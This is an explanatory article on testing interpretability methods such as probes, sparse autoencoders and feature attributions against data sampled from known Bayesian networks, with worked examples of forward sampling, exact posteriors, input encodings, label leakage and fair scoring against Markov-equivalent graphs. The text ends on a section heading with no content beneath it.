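# Testing interpretability methods on data sampled from known Bayesian networks

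## Bayesian networks and the need for a known answer

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model represents internally and how it reaches its outputs. Its results are often claims about a variable, for example that a language model keeps track of whether a film review is favourable, or that a classifier's diagnosis depends on the patient's age. Such claims are hard to check because no programmer put the variable into the model, and natural data such as text, photographs or medical records come with no complete list of variables and dependences. One remedy is for a researcher to write down a small Bayesian network, which is a kind of probability model, draw samples from it and train a neural network on them. She can then compare an interpretability method's results with the Bayesian network.

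### The methods and their claims

Researchers have tested five kinds of method in this way.

- A **probe** is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a variable from a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input.
- A **sparse autoencoder** rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction is one feature.
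- A **feature attribution** gives each input a score for its contribution to a model's output. A common recipe is to alter or remove the input and take the change in the output as its score.
- A **concept-based model** predicts named, human-readable variables first and its final answer from them.
- An **intervention** sets a variable, or an internal activation, to a chosen value, and the researcher observes what changes.

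Most of these methods return an answer whether or not there is anything to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scan study in which standard statistics found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish. It includes a small demonstration of the same problem, in which 300 sentences from film reviews are passed through a version of BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. Many components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentences, and a probe predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. According to the paper, the individual correlations would probably not survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's result is harder to dismiss. Presumably the words of a review affect the activations even when the weights are random, so sentiment can be read from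 a model that has learned nothing about it.

We know that a network with random weights contains no learned mechanism, but the "true features" of a trained language model are unknown, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Researchers therefore rank sparse autoencoders by proxy scores, which can be high even when an autoencoder has not learned good features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of sparse autoencoders at or near random values, and these versions still reached 0.87 on an automated interpretability score, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

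A second difficulty with natural data, which better scores would not remove, is that variables can be correlated. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model that has to pick a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron drives the choice of the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men, which would be unobjectionable. Both readings fit every training example. Only inputs with a doctor who is not a man, or a man who is not a doctor, can distinguish them, and a researcher using natural data is limited to the inputs that exist.

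Known answers can also come from sources other than Bayesian networks. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) puts a known rule into the model itself by fine-tuning a language model to follow a randomly drawn decision tree. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses no language model and generates artificial activations from a known set of features. With a Bayesian network, the researcher chooses how the data are generated and the model learns from them. This is closer to how real models come about, but it leaves the researcher without a record of what the model learned. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth, namely what produced the labels and what the model's prediction depends on. A known Bayesian network provides the first kind by construction. According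 to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still an open question whether explanations of a model's mechanism have an objective ground truth at all.

### What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network has two parts. The first is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are random variables. Arrows connect some of the nodes, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The second part is a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. For a discrete variable, this is a conditional probability table. Each row gives the probabilities of the variable's values for one combination of its parents' values, so a variable without parents has a single row.

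Together the two parts determine the probability of every possible combination of values, by multiplication:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

*A Bayesian Method for Constructing Bayesian Belief Networks from Databases* (Cooper and Herskovits, 2013; dates from 1991) gives an example with three variables in a chain, x1 → x2 → x3, each either present or absent. x1 is present with probability 0.6. x2 is present with probability 0.8 if x1 is present and 0.3 if not, and x3 with probability 0.9 if x2 is present and 0.15 if not. The probability that all three are present is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. Other probabilities require a sum. For example, if x1 is present, x3 can be present with or without x2, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

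The missing arrow from x1 to x3 matters as much as the two arrows in the graph. Once x2 is known to be present, the probability of x3 is 0.9, whatever the value of x1. In general, A and B are conditionally independent given C if P(A | B, C) = P(A | C) for all their values, that is, if B carries no further information about A once C is known. Every missing arrow implies some independence of this sort, which is why a Bayesian network can specify a distribution with fewer numbers. An arbitrary distribution over three binary variables takes seven numbers, and this one takes five. The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. ALARM, a network about anaesthesia problems in the operating room, has 37 variables and 46 arrows, and its full table of joint probabilities would have about 10^17 entries.

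The posterior of a variable is its probability given the observed variables. It can be computed exactly from the full network, at least for small networks. A latent variable is part of the network, and the researcher samples it along with the rest but withholds it from the model. Because the data is artificial, she still has the variable's value for every sample and can check whether a probe for it is right.

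### The running example: one cause, two copies

The smallest network with a hidden common cause has three variables. X takes the value + or −, each with probability 1/2. Its two children, Y1 and Y2, each independently copy X with probability p and otherwise take the opposite value. The graph is Y1 ← X → Y2. The coupling strength p ranges from 0.5, where the children do not depend on X, to 1, where they are exact copies of it. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained small transformers on symbols sampled from networks of this form.

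At p = 0.8 the product formula gives eight probabilities.

| X | Y1 | Y2 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| + | + | − | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| + | − | + | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| + | − | − | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| − | + | + | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| − | + | − | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| − | − | + | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| − | − | − | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

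Suppose that X is latent and both children are +. Two rows of the table match these observations, one where X is + (probability 0.32) and one where it is not (probability 0.02). The posterior probability that X is + is therefore 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.02), or about 0.94. It is 0.8 after observing a single + child, and it returns to 0.5 if the two children disagree.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any observation, the odds that X is + are 1 to 1. Each + child multiplies them by p/(1 − p), which is 4 at p = 0.8, and each − child divides them by the same factor. Two + children make the odds 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, again 0.94. On a logarithmic scale, each + child adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)), about 1.39 here, and each − child subtracts it. Mohammadpour and Franke use this λ as their unit of belief. The belief about X can then be 0, ±λ or ±2λ while X is unobserved, and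 is plus or minus infinity once X has appeared. An ideal predictor has to keep track of this quantity (and of which variables have already appeared), so there is a definite number to look for inside a model.

The children are dependent, although no arrow joins them. Each is + half the time, so if they were independent, both would be + in 0.25 of all samples. In the table, the proportion is 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. Learning that Y1 is + raises the probability that Y2 is + from 0.5 to 0.68, because it makes X = + more likely. This effect disappears if X is already known, so X is said to "screen off" the children from each other. For example, given X = +, Y2 is + with probability 0.8 whatever the value of Y1.

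### Chain, common cause and common effect

If two variables A and B each have an arrow to or from a middle variable M, but no arrow between them, the three variables form one of three patterns.

| Pattern | Graph | A and B when M is unknown | A and B when M is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → M → B | dependent | independent |
| Common cause | A ← M → B | dependent | independent |
| Common effect | A → M ← B | independent | dependent |

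The last row is the exception, because knowing the common effect makes independent causes dependent. For example, two fair coins are tossed independently, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. Once we know the bell has rung, the probability that the first coin is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin is tails, the first must be heads.

In larger graphs, the three patterns combine along paths. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) states the general rule, called d-separation. A path between two variables is open if every common effect on it is known or has a known descendant, and every other variable along it is unknown. If no path between two variables is open, they are independent given what is known.

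The first two rows of the table are identical, which limits what anyone can recover from samples. Reversing one arrow of the running example gives the chain Y1 → X → Y2. If Y1 is + half the time, and X copies Y1 and Y2 copies X with probability 0.8 each, the probability of three pluses is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, as before. The other seven entries also match, so no one can distinguish the two graphs using samples, however many they have. A common effect does produce a distinctive pattern of independence, so structure can be partly recoverable. A fair test should therefore not penalize a method for missing an arrow's direction when the data don't determine it. Mohammadpour and Franke note this limit in their own design, where the parent's precise causal role cannot be recovered.

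Latent variables cause a different problem. If X is withheld, someone who assumes that there are no hidden common causes would naturally conclude from the 0.34 that Y1 and Y2 are directly linked. That mistake could go unnoticed on natural data, but here the known graph shows that it is wrong.

Two variables can also be independent in the data even though an arrow connects them. In an example from Averin and colleagues, one variable affects another both directly and through a third, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the running example, variables connected by arrows are also independent when p = 0.5, because the arrows then have no effect.

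### An older practice in structure learning

Researchers in structure learning, the field that tries to reconstruct a Bayesian network's graph from data, were testing methods on samples from known networks long before interpretability researchers did. An early example is *Kutató* (Herskovits and Cooper, 2013), first published in 1990. The program it describes started with no arrows and repeatedly added the one that most reduced the entropy (roughly, the remaining uncertainty) of the distribution. From 1,000 cases sampled from a five-variable network, it rebuilt the graph exactly and estimated every conditional probability to within 0.04. From 10,000 cases sampled from the ALARM network, it recovered 44 of the 46 arrows and added two incorrect ones.

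The successor program, K2, did better on ALARM. From 10,000 cases it recovered the original graph except for one missing arrow and one extra, and 3,000 cases gave the same result. But Cooper and Herskovits had supplied an ordering of the variables consistent with the true arrows, so K2 didn't have to infer the direction of any arrow.

The two errors had different causes. K2 added the extra arrow because its greedy search chooses parents one by one. It missed the other arrow because the 10,000 cases did not strongly support it. Nobody could have identified either error without the true graph. Interpretability researchers also need to distinguish errors caused by the method from errors caused by the data, but they have a further possible source of error. Cooper and Herskovits ran their program directly on the samples, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder is applied to a model that has learned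 from the samples, perhaps badly.

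## Forward sampling and the dataset it produces

Forward sampling turns a Bayesian network into a dataset, one row at a time. It needs only the graph and the conditional probability tables.

1. Put the variables in an order in which every parent comes before its children. At least one such order exists, because the graph has no cycles.
2. Go through the variables in this order. For each one, find the row of its table that matches the values already drawn for its parents, and draw a value with the probabilities in that row.
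3. Record the values of all variables, including those the model will not see.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough samples.

### Two samples by hand

In the running example, X must be sampled first, and Y1 and Y2 can follow in either order. To draw a value, a computer can take a random number between 0 and 1 and return + if it is below the probability of +. That probability is 0.5 for X. At p = 0.8, it is 0.8 for each child if X is + and 0.2 if X is −. Suppose the random numbers are 0.37, 0.62 and 0.91 for the first sample, and 0.74, 0.15 and 0.48 for the second.

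| Sample | Variable | Probability of + | Random number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.5 | 0.37 | + |
| 1 | Y1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | + |
| 1 | Y2 | 0.8 | 0.91 | − |
| 2 | X | 0.5 | 0.74 | − |
| 2 | Y1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | + |
| 2 | Y2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | − |

Y1 is + and Y2 is − in both samples, but X differs. A model given only the children cannot distinguish the two samples, but the researcher has recorded the value of X for each.

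Forward sampling produces the first combination (+, +, −) with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, which matches the product formula. The two agree for every network because each variable's draw contributes one factor, P(x | parents of x), and the joint distribution is defined as the product of these factors.

Unlike drawing from the full joint table, forward sampling doesn't require writing that table down. For ALARM, each sample takes 37 draws, one per variable, while the joint table would have more than 10^16 entries. Both methods produce rare combinations equally often, so one with probability 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand rows either way. Forward sampling therefore doesn't fix the poor representation of rare combinations in finite samples, which *Synthetic data generation with probabilistic Bayesian Networks* (Gogoshin, Branciamore and Rodin, 2021) gives as another reason to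 draw variable by variable.

*Propagating Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks by Probabilistic Logic Sampling* (Henrion, 1986; often cited as 1988) introduced forward sampling under the name logic sampling. Henrion wanted to compute probabilities, but the exact algorithms of the time either required a graph with at most one path between any two variables or could take exponentially long. He instead estimated probabilities from many simulated cases. For example, the probability of a disease given a symptom is roughly the proportion of simulated cases with the symptom that also have the disease, and more cases give a more precise estimate. Researchers who test interpretability methods use the same procedure but keep the simulated cases as a dataset.

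### Latent values and exact posteriors

The researcher can compute the exact posterior of a latent variable for every sample, as well as record its value. The simplest method is enumeration, which fixes the observed variables, goes through every combination of values of the hidden ones, and adds up the products of the conditional probabilities.

With k hidden binary variables, the sum has 2^k products, which is 2 in the running example, about a million for 20 variables and about a trillion for 40. Other exact algorithms exploit the missing arrows to avoid much of this work. *A Randomized Approximation Analysis of Logic Sampling* (2013), a reissue of a paper from around 1990, mentions Pearl's message passing and a triangulation method by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter. But the general problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it quickly for every network could also quickly solve 3-satisfiability,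 a standard hard problem in logic for which no one knows a fast algorithm.

If only one variable is hidden, computing its posterior takes little work in a network of any size, because the posterior depends only on the variable's Markov blanket. The blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. For each possible value of the hidden variable, the researcher multiplies the variable's table entry by the entries of its children, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

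### Interventions and counterfactuals

The network can also produce data on what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention in the usual way, as removing all arrows into a variable and setting its value. In practice, the sampler assigns the chosen value instead of drawing one, and draws the other variables as before.

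Suppose we set Y1 to +. X comes before Y1 in the order, so X is still + half the time, and so is Y2. But observing that Y1 is + raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.68. If the graph is instead the chain Y1 → X → Y2 with the same joint distribution, setting Y1 to + also raises them to 0.8 and 0.68. So an intervention can distinguish these two graphs, which no number of ordinary samples could do.

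A counterfactual concerns a particular sample. In the second sample, X was −, Y1 was + and Y2 was −. To find out what the children would have been if X had been +, it is natural to set X to + and reuse the children's random numbers, 0.15 and 0.48. Both are below 0.8, so both children would have been +.

However, this answer depends on how the computer turned random numbers into values, which the tables do not specify. A second rule with the same table has a child copy X if its random number is below 0.8 and take the opposite value otherwise. Under the first rule, a + child of a − parent must have had a random number below 0.2, so it would still be + if X were +. Under the second rule, the same child must have had a number of at least 0.8, so it would again take the opposite of X and be −. Both rules produce the same distributions under observation and under every intervention, but they give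 opposite answers to this question.

Counterfactuals therefore require a structural causal model. De Felice and colleagues define this as a model in which each variable is a function of its parents and of an external variable that summarizes all other influences on it. In the example, the random numbers are the external variables and the rule is the function. A researcher who wants counterfactual ground truth has to choose the functions herself and save the random numbers with the samples.

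### Sampling under a condition

Sometimes a researcher needs samples in which certain variables always have given values, such as a test set in which both children are +. Setting both children to + and drawing X as usual would be wrong. X would then be + half the time, as it would be under an intervention, but its posterior probability of being + is 0.94. This happens because forward sampling draws causes before their effects, so an observed effect never changes the probabilities of its cause.

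The simple remedy is to draw complete samples and discard those that do not match. Both children are + in 34% of samples, so 66% are rejected, and the researcher draws about three samples for each one she keeps. The number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of observed variables. Suppose X has ten children, and she wants five particular ones to be + and the other five −. This pattern has probability 0.8^5 × 0.2^5, or about 0.0001, for either value of X, so she has to draw about 9,500 samples for each one she keeps.

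*Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chin and Cooper, 2013), a reissue of a paper from the 1980s, examines an alternative by Pearl that allows any number of variables to be clamped to given values. It starts from a complete set of values and repeatedly redraws each unclamped variable, given the current values of its Markov blanket. This wastes no samples, but successive samples resemble each other. According to *Bayesian Belief Network Inference Using Simulation*, the method converged much more slowly than expected on certain networks because parts of the network tended to become fixed. The running example shows this effect at p = 0.99. With nothing clamped, X changes its value only about once in 100 rounds, because X and its children tend to keep each other's values fixed.

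In small networks a researcher can avoid both methods. She can compute the posterior by enumeration and draw the hidden variables from it directly.

### How many samples are enough

The frequencies in a finite dataset differ from the probabilities in the tables. If an event has probability q, its frequency in N independent samples is typically off by about √(q(1 − q)/N). For two + children (q = 0.34), that is 0.047 with 100 samples and 0.0047 with 10,000, so reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. For rare events, the error is large relative to the probability. The combination of X = + with two − children has probability 0.02, so it has a 13% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

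In larger networks, most combinations of values are rare. Gogoshin and colleagues computed the exact probability of each of the 3^8 = 6,561 combinations in a network of eight variables with three values each. A dataset of 10,000 samples would contain only one or two per combination on average. They compared the sampled distribution with the exact one for samples of increasing size, up to a million, and the difference shrank toward zero. But they warn that even a modestly sized network can require a substantial number of samples.

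A model can therefore fit its training data accurately and still be wrong about the network. If Y2 happened to be + in 70% of the training samples with a + Y1, a model that learned 0.70 instead of the network's 0.68 would have fit its data correctly. Mohammadpour and Franke largely avoid this problem by drawing a fresh batch of samples for every training step. De Felice and colleagues generated 10,000 samples from each of their networks and used 70% of them for training, so their models saw the same 7,000 rows repeatedly.

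### Where the graphs and tables come from

The running example is a hand-written network. Writing the network by hand gives the researcher the most control, since she can choose a graph that poses exactly the problem she wants to study and vary one number at a time. But a method might succeed on one graph for reasons that do not carry over to others.

Researchers usually generate the graphs at random. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every possible arrow is present with the same probability, independently of the others. Numbering the variables and allowing arrows only from lower to higher numbers rules out cycles. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, generated such graphs over four to eight binary latent variables, with an expected number of arrows of one, two or three times the number of variables. Four variables allow at most six arrows, so the denser settings can't have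 been met exactly at the smallest sizes. They drew the probabilities in the tables uniformly from [0.2, 0.8], so no value is impossible or certain given the parents.

Fixing the expected number of arrows in advance matters because sparse graphs are a tiny fraction of all possible graphs. Gogoshin and colleagues count the possible graphs over 16 variables in a given order, which have at most 120 arrows. There are 120 graphs with one arrow, about 840 billion with eight, and more than 10^34 with 60. Someone who picked uniformly among all graphs would get close to 60 arrows almost every time and would hardly ever test a method on a sparse graph.

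Random tables have a bias of their own. A common recipe is to draw each row uniformly from all possible distributions, which is a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. Take a binary variable with one binary parent. Its overall probability of being + is

z = t·a + (1 − t)·b

where t is the parent's probability of being +, and a and b are the two entries in the child's table. Gogoshin and colleagues show that if t, a and b are all uniform between 0 and 1, then z is not. Its density is −2[z ln z + (1 − z) ln(1 − z)], which is highest at z = 1/2 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Averaging pulls the child toward even odds. The effect becomes stronger with more parents and may accumulate further down the graph, so variables far from the roots almost never have lopsided distributions. One remedy they suggest is to vary the Dirichlet parameters.

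The third source is published networks. De Felice and colleagues used five from the bnlearn repository, a public collection of Bayesian networks from earlier research.

| Network | Subject | Variables | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | lung disease | 8 | 8 |
| Sachs | protein and phospholipid levels in human cells | 11 | 17 |
| Insurance | car insurance risks | 27 | 52 |
| ALARM | patient monitoring | 37 | 46 |
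| Hailfinder | severe summer hail in northeastern Colorado | 56 | 66 |

These networks look more like real problems than random ones do, and no interpretability researcher designed them to suit her own method. Their fame is a drawback if a pretrained language model takes part in the test. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, point out that networks such as Asia and Sachs are probably in the training data of language models, which could then reproduce the graph from memory. (A small transformer trained from scratch on samples has no such memory.)

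Li and Russo generated 54 random graphs with 5, 10 or 15 variables. They matched each graph to a part of CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect relations extracted from web text, to give the variables real names such as "virus" and "fever". They then filled in the probability tables at random and drew samples. A language model may know some of the individual links, but it is unlikely to have seen the whole graph.

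### A software generator

PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models with the package name torch_concepts, includes a generator for small networks. The user lists the variables, their numbers of values, the arrows and the tables. The program sorts the variables so that parents come first, looks up the matching part of each table, draws a value and repeats this 10,000 times by default. (Not every such tool works with tables. For example, bn_testing generates random Erdős–Rényi graphs but currently supports only additive models.)

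The torch_concepts source code always draws variables without parents from a uniform distribution, which affects the ground truth. This is fine for X in the running example, but a variable that should be present 60% of the time needs a workaround, such as a dummy parent whose value makes no difference.

If the user supplies no conditional probability tables, the program draws them from a Dirichlet distribution. It does this before setting its random seed, so the same seed does not guarantee the same tables, and it does not include them in the files it saves. To compute posteriors later, a user needs to save the tables separately or write them by hand.

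When the user declares a variable latent, the program removes it from the labels and removes every arrow that touches it from the saved graph. In the running example with X latent, the saved graph has no arrow between Y1 and Y2, although the two are dependent. Similarly, if M is latent in a chain A → M → B, the saved graph has no arrow between A and B, even though A influences B. A researcher who scored a method against the saved graph would therefore count the detection of a real dependence as an error.

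### From sampled values to model inputs

A neural network cannot take "X = +, Y1 = +, Y2 = −" as input directly. The researcher has to choose an encoding, and some encodings contain part of the answer.

The obvious way to write samples for a transformer is to use one token per variable, always in the same order. Suppose X is the parent of Y1 and Y2, and every sample reads X, Y1, Y2. An ideal predictor needs only the first token to predict the third, because Y1 and Y2 are independent given X. If the model's attention (the operation that moves information between positions) follows the same pattern, a map of it will show links from X to both children and none between the children, which looks like a perfect recovery of the graph.

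If the order is instead Y1, Y2, X, the best prediction of Y2 uses Y1, and the best prediction of X uses both children. The same kind of map would show a link between the children that is absent from the network, and two arrows pointing the wrong way. In both cases attention follows whatever helps predict the next token, and it matches the graph in the first case only because the researcher put the cause first.

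Mohammadpour and Franke criticize earlier experiments in which each token depended only on the token a fixed number of positions before it. Token positions and the true process coincided by design, so these experiments could not distinguish causal mechanisms within the model from causal processes behind the data.

Their own encoding uses a different symbol for each value of each variable, so the running example has six symbols. The three symbols of a sample appear in random order, so a symbol's position carries no information about its variable or value. A delimiter separates one sample from the next. The training data mix three versions of the network, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each version has its own alphabet, so the first symbol of a sample is enough to determine p. The symbols themselves don't indicate which ones stand for the parent, so the model has to learn this from how they occur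 together.

Even after shuffling, each sample contains every variable exactly once, so after two symbols a model can identify the remaining variable by elimination. Only predicting its value requires inference about X.

A researcher can also give each combination of values its own token, which takes eight tokens in the running example, or four if X is latent. This loses no information, but the tokens don't show the variables' individual values. The token for (+, +, +) is no more similar to the one for (+, +, −) than to the one for (−, −, −). If each sample is a single token without context, a model can learn only eight frequencies, and it can do so without representing X. The encoding is informative only in sequences where earlier tokens help predict later ones. Each additional binary variable also doubles the vocabulary, so Asia would need 256 tokens.

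**Binary mixing.** Liu and colleagues start from a similar code, with one position for each combination of the latent values, then shuffle the positions at random and write each position's number in binary. With three latent variables, each of the eight combinations gets an arbitrary three-digit code. The first digit is 1 for four of the eight combinations. There are 70 ways to choose those four, and the digit matches a single variable or its opposite in only 6 of them. So a model usually can't determine a latent variable from any one input.

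Different shuffles give different digits, and Liu and colleagues had 24 to choose from in their three-variable experiment. They hid one observed digit at a time and trained a network to predict it from the others. How much information the input retains about the latent values depends on how many digits the model sees. With few digits, several combinations of latent values fit the same input, and a model can only assign probabilities to them. With enough digits, the input determines the latent values exactly, so the task becomes decoding rather than inference under uncertainty. As expected, linear classifiers recovered the latent values more accurately as the number of observed digits increased.

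**Autoencoder embeddings.** Concept-based models normally predict concepts from an input such as an image, but a row from the Asia network is already a list of concepts. To create an input, De Felice and colleagues passed the values through an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate vector. They mixed this vector, which has 32 numbers for Asia and up to 128 for Hailfinder, half and half with random noise. They did this to make the concepts harder to retrieve.

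In torch_concepts, the autoencoder's input always includes the variable that the model is supposed to predict, because the program feeds it every variable, even the latent ones. Suppose the task is to predict Y2, with X and Y1 as concepts. Someone who knew both concepts could predict Y2 correctly at most 80% of the time. If the embedding also contains Y2, a model can get close to 100% by reading Y2 from the embedding, and it does not need X. A feature attribution that gave X no weight would then describe the model correctly but disagree with the graph.

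Because the network is known, a researcher can compute the best possible accuracy from the exact posterior. If a model clearly exceeds that accuracy on a large test set, the label has leaked into the input. Accuracy below the limit does not rule out a leak, since noise can mask one. Whether a leak is a fault depends on the purpose of the dataset. A photograph of a bird shows its species along with its beak and wings, so an embedding that encodes every variable, including the label, is a reasonable imitation of an image, but it is a poor basis for testing whether a model infers an effect from its causes.

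**Text written by a language model.** Large language models are built to take text as input, but text is the hardest of these encodings to control. For example, a language model could turn each row of the Asia data into a short case note. It might add a cough that is not in the row to a smoker's note, because smokers in its training data often cough. The notes would then contain a dependence that is not in the tables. The model might also omit values. Extracting the values from the text and comparing them with the row would catch some of these errors.

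The text can also leak the graph. Li and Russo showed a language model the true graph and had it write descriptions of the variables (not of samples), with instructions not to state any causal link. They then prompted language models to propose the directions of arrows from the names and descriptions. Because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the true graph, Li and Russo treat this condition as more informative than realistic documentation, and they also ran the test with names only. Neutral labels such as X1 and X2 would have removed the leak, but they would also have prevented the language models from applying their knowledge of the world, which was the reason for using the models.

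## Scoring a method, and what the known network says about the model

An interpretability method may return the value of a variable, a list of unnamed features, a graph or a set of attributions. Each type of output needs its own score, and a low score does not always mean the method failed. The samples may not determine the answer, or the model may work differently from the network that produced its training data.

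### Probes and the exact posterior

The simplest score for a probe is its accuracy, the proportion of samples for which it predicts the correct value. Suppose a model has seen one child of X at p = 0.8, and a probe reads X from the model's activations. The child has the same value as X in 80% of samples, and nothing else in the input gives information about X, so even a perfect probe on a perfect model is right only 80% of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy comes from computing the exact posterior and always guessing the most probable value. Without the known network, a researcher who measured 79% could not tell whether the result was mediocre or nearly the best possible.

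A good predictor cannot carry the value of X, because its input does not determine that value, but it can carry the posterior. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, derive this from the idea of a predictive sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the tokens so far that predicts the next token as well as the tokens themselves do. If the past affects the next token only through a latent state, the posterior over that state is such a summary. In the running example,

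P(Y2 = + | Y1) = 0.8 × P(X = + | Y1) + 0.2 × P(X = − | Y1)

After a + child, the probability of another + child is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that treated X = + as certain would predict 0.8, which is overconfident.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes from step to step and produces one token at each step. They trained small transformers on such sequences, with four states and 64 tokens. In one setting, a linear probe on the transformer's internal vector after n tokens recovered the posterior over the next state with 90.8% accuracy, but the corresponding state on the single most likely path with only 59.8%. This comparison is not quite fair, because the algorithm that finds the most likely path uses the whole sequence, including tokens the transformer has not yet seen. One token later, accuracy for the most likely path rose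 to 80.8%, so part of the gap is due to missing information. The experiment also shows how easily a researcher can choose a target that the model lacks the information to predict accurately.

Accuracy can also hide whether a model uses all its evidence. Suppose both children have appeared. If they agree, which happens in 68% of samples, the best guess about X is right with probability 0.94, and if they disagree, it is right half the time. The overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, the same as after one child, so a model that used only the first child could still reach the highest possible accuracy.

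Scoring the probe against the exact log-odds exposes the difference. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe's output explains. In units of λ, the exact log-odds after two children are 2, 0 or −2. Someone who knows only that the first child was + can do no better than predict their average, 1.36. Over all samples this gives an R² of 0.68, compared with 1 for a model that uses both children. (Once X itself has appeared, the log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to leave those positions out or use probabilities.)

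A high R² is weaker evidence than it may seem, for two reasons. First, before Y2 appears, the predicted probability of Y2 = + is 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the posterior probability of X = +, so a probe can recover q from the output of any model that predicts accurately, whatever the model computes internally. Second, the log-odds after two children are a sum of contributions from each child, so a linear probe can compute them from activations that only store the two tokens.

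### Matching features and comparing graphs

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features without names. To score them, a researcher can compute the absolute correlation of every feature with every true variable and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. If feature 1 is the opposite of X, feature 2 is Y2 and feature 3 is Y1, the average absolute correlation is 1, as it should be.

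However, bad features also get credit when the true variables are correlated. At p = 0.8, X has a correlation of 0.6 with each child, so an autoencoder that learned only three copies of X would still score (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73. This can be fixed by computing the children's correlations separately for the samples where X is + and those where it is −. A copy of X is constant within each group, so it gets no credit for Y1 or Y2.

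The standard score for graphs is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one has to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into the other. Kutató's reconstruction of ALARM, with two arrows missing and two extra, has a distance of 4, and K2's has a distance of 2. These scores also need a baseline. An empty graph has a distance of 46, because arrows join only 46 of ALARM's 666 pairs of variables, yet it is right about 93% of the pairs.

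A neural network does not come with a graph, so the researcher must first construct one, for instance by drawing an arrow wherever an attribution exceeds some threshold. The distance then also depends on the threshold, so she should report it for several thresholds.

### What samples leave open

If a method reports the chain Y1 → X → Y2 instead of the true common cause Y1 ← X → Y2, the structural Hamming distance is 1, although samples cannot distinguish the two graphs. This holds for any probability tables, not just those of the running example, since

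P(x) P(y1 | x) P(y2 | x) = P(y1) P(x | y1) P(y2 | x)

The first two factors on each side multiply to P(x, y1). Such graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects of unjoined parents. The chain in the other direction, Y1 ← X ← Y2, is therefore in the same class, but the common effect Y1 → X ← Y2 is not.

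A fair score compares equivalence classes of graphs. The researcher keeps an arrowhead only if every graph in the class has it, and leaves the other links undirected. Both chains and the common cause then become Y1 — X — Y2, so the distance between any two of them is 0. The common effect keeps both arrowheads and is at a distance of 2 from the others. If the model's training data included interventions, the data determine more arrowheads, and the researcher can require those in the score too.

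A score should not require a method to recover the names of latent values either, because the data cannot reveal them. If X is latent, we can swap the names of its + and − values and swap the matching rows in its children's tables. The distribution of the children, Y1 and Y2, doesn't change, so a model trained on them cannot learn which names we chose. Three latent values can be named in six ways, and the researcher should use the naming that best fits the method's output.

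Sometimes the data don't determine the values of latent variables, let alone their names. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a transformer trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text contained the program and the robot's initial and final states, but not the states in between. Suppose the only program in the data is "put marker, turn right". The first command might put down a marker and the second turn the robot right. Or the first might send the robot to a random location, and the second bring it back, put down the marker and turn it right. Both accounts lead to the same final state but differ about the intermediate one. Jin and Rinard call a latent value "bound" if the training data determine it, given the set of rules under consideration, and "free" if they do not. If a probe fails on a free value, the model may have learned a different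 account that fits the data equally well.

### Attributions computed from the true distribution

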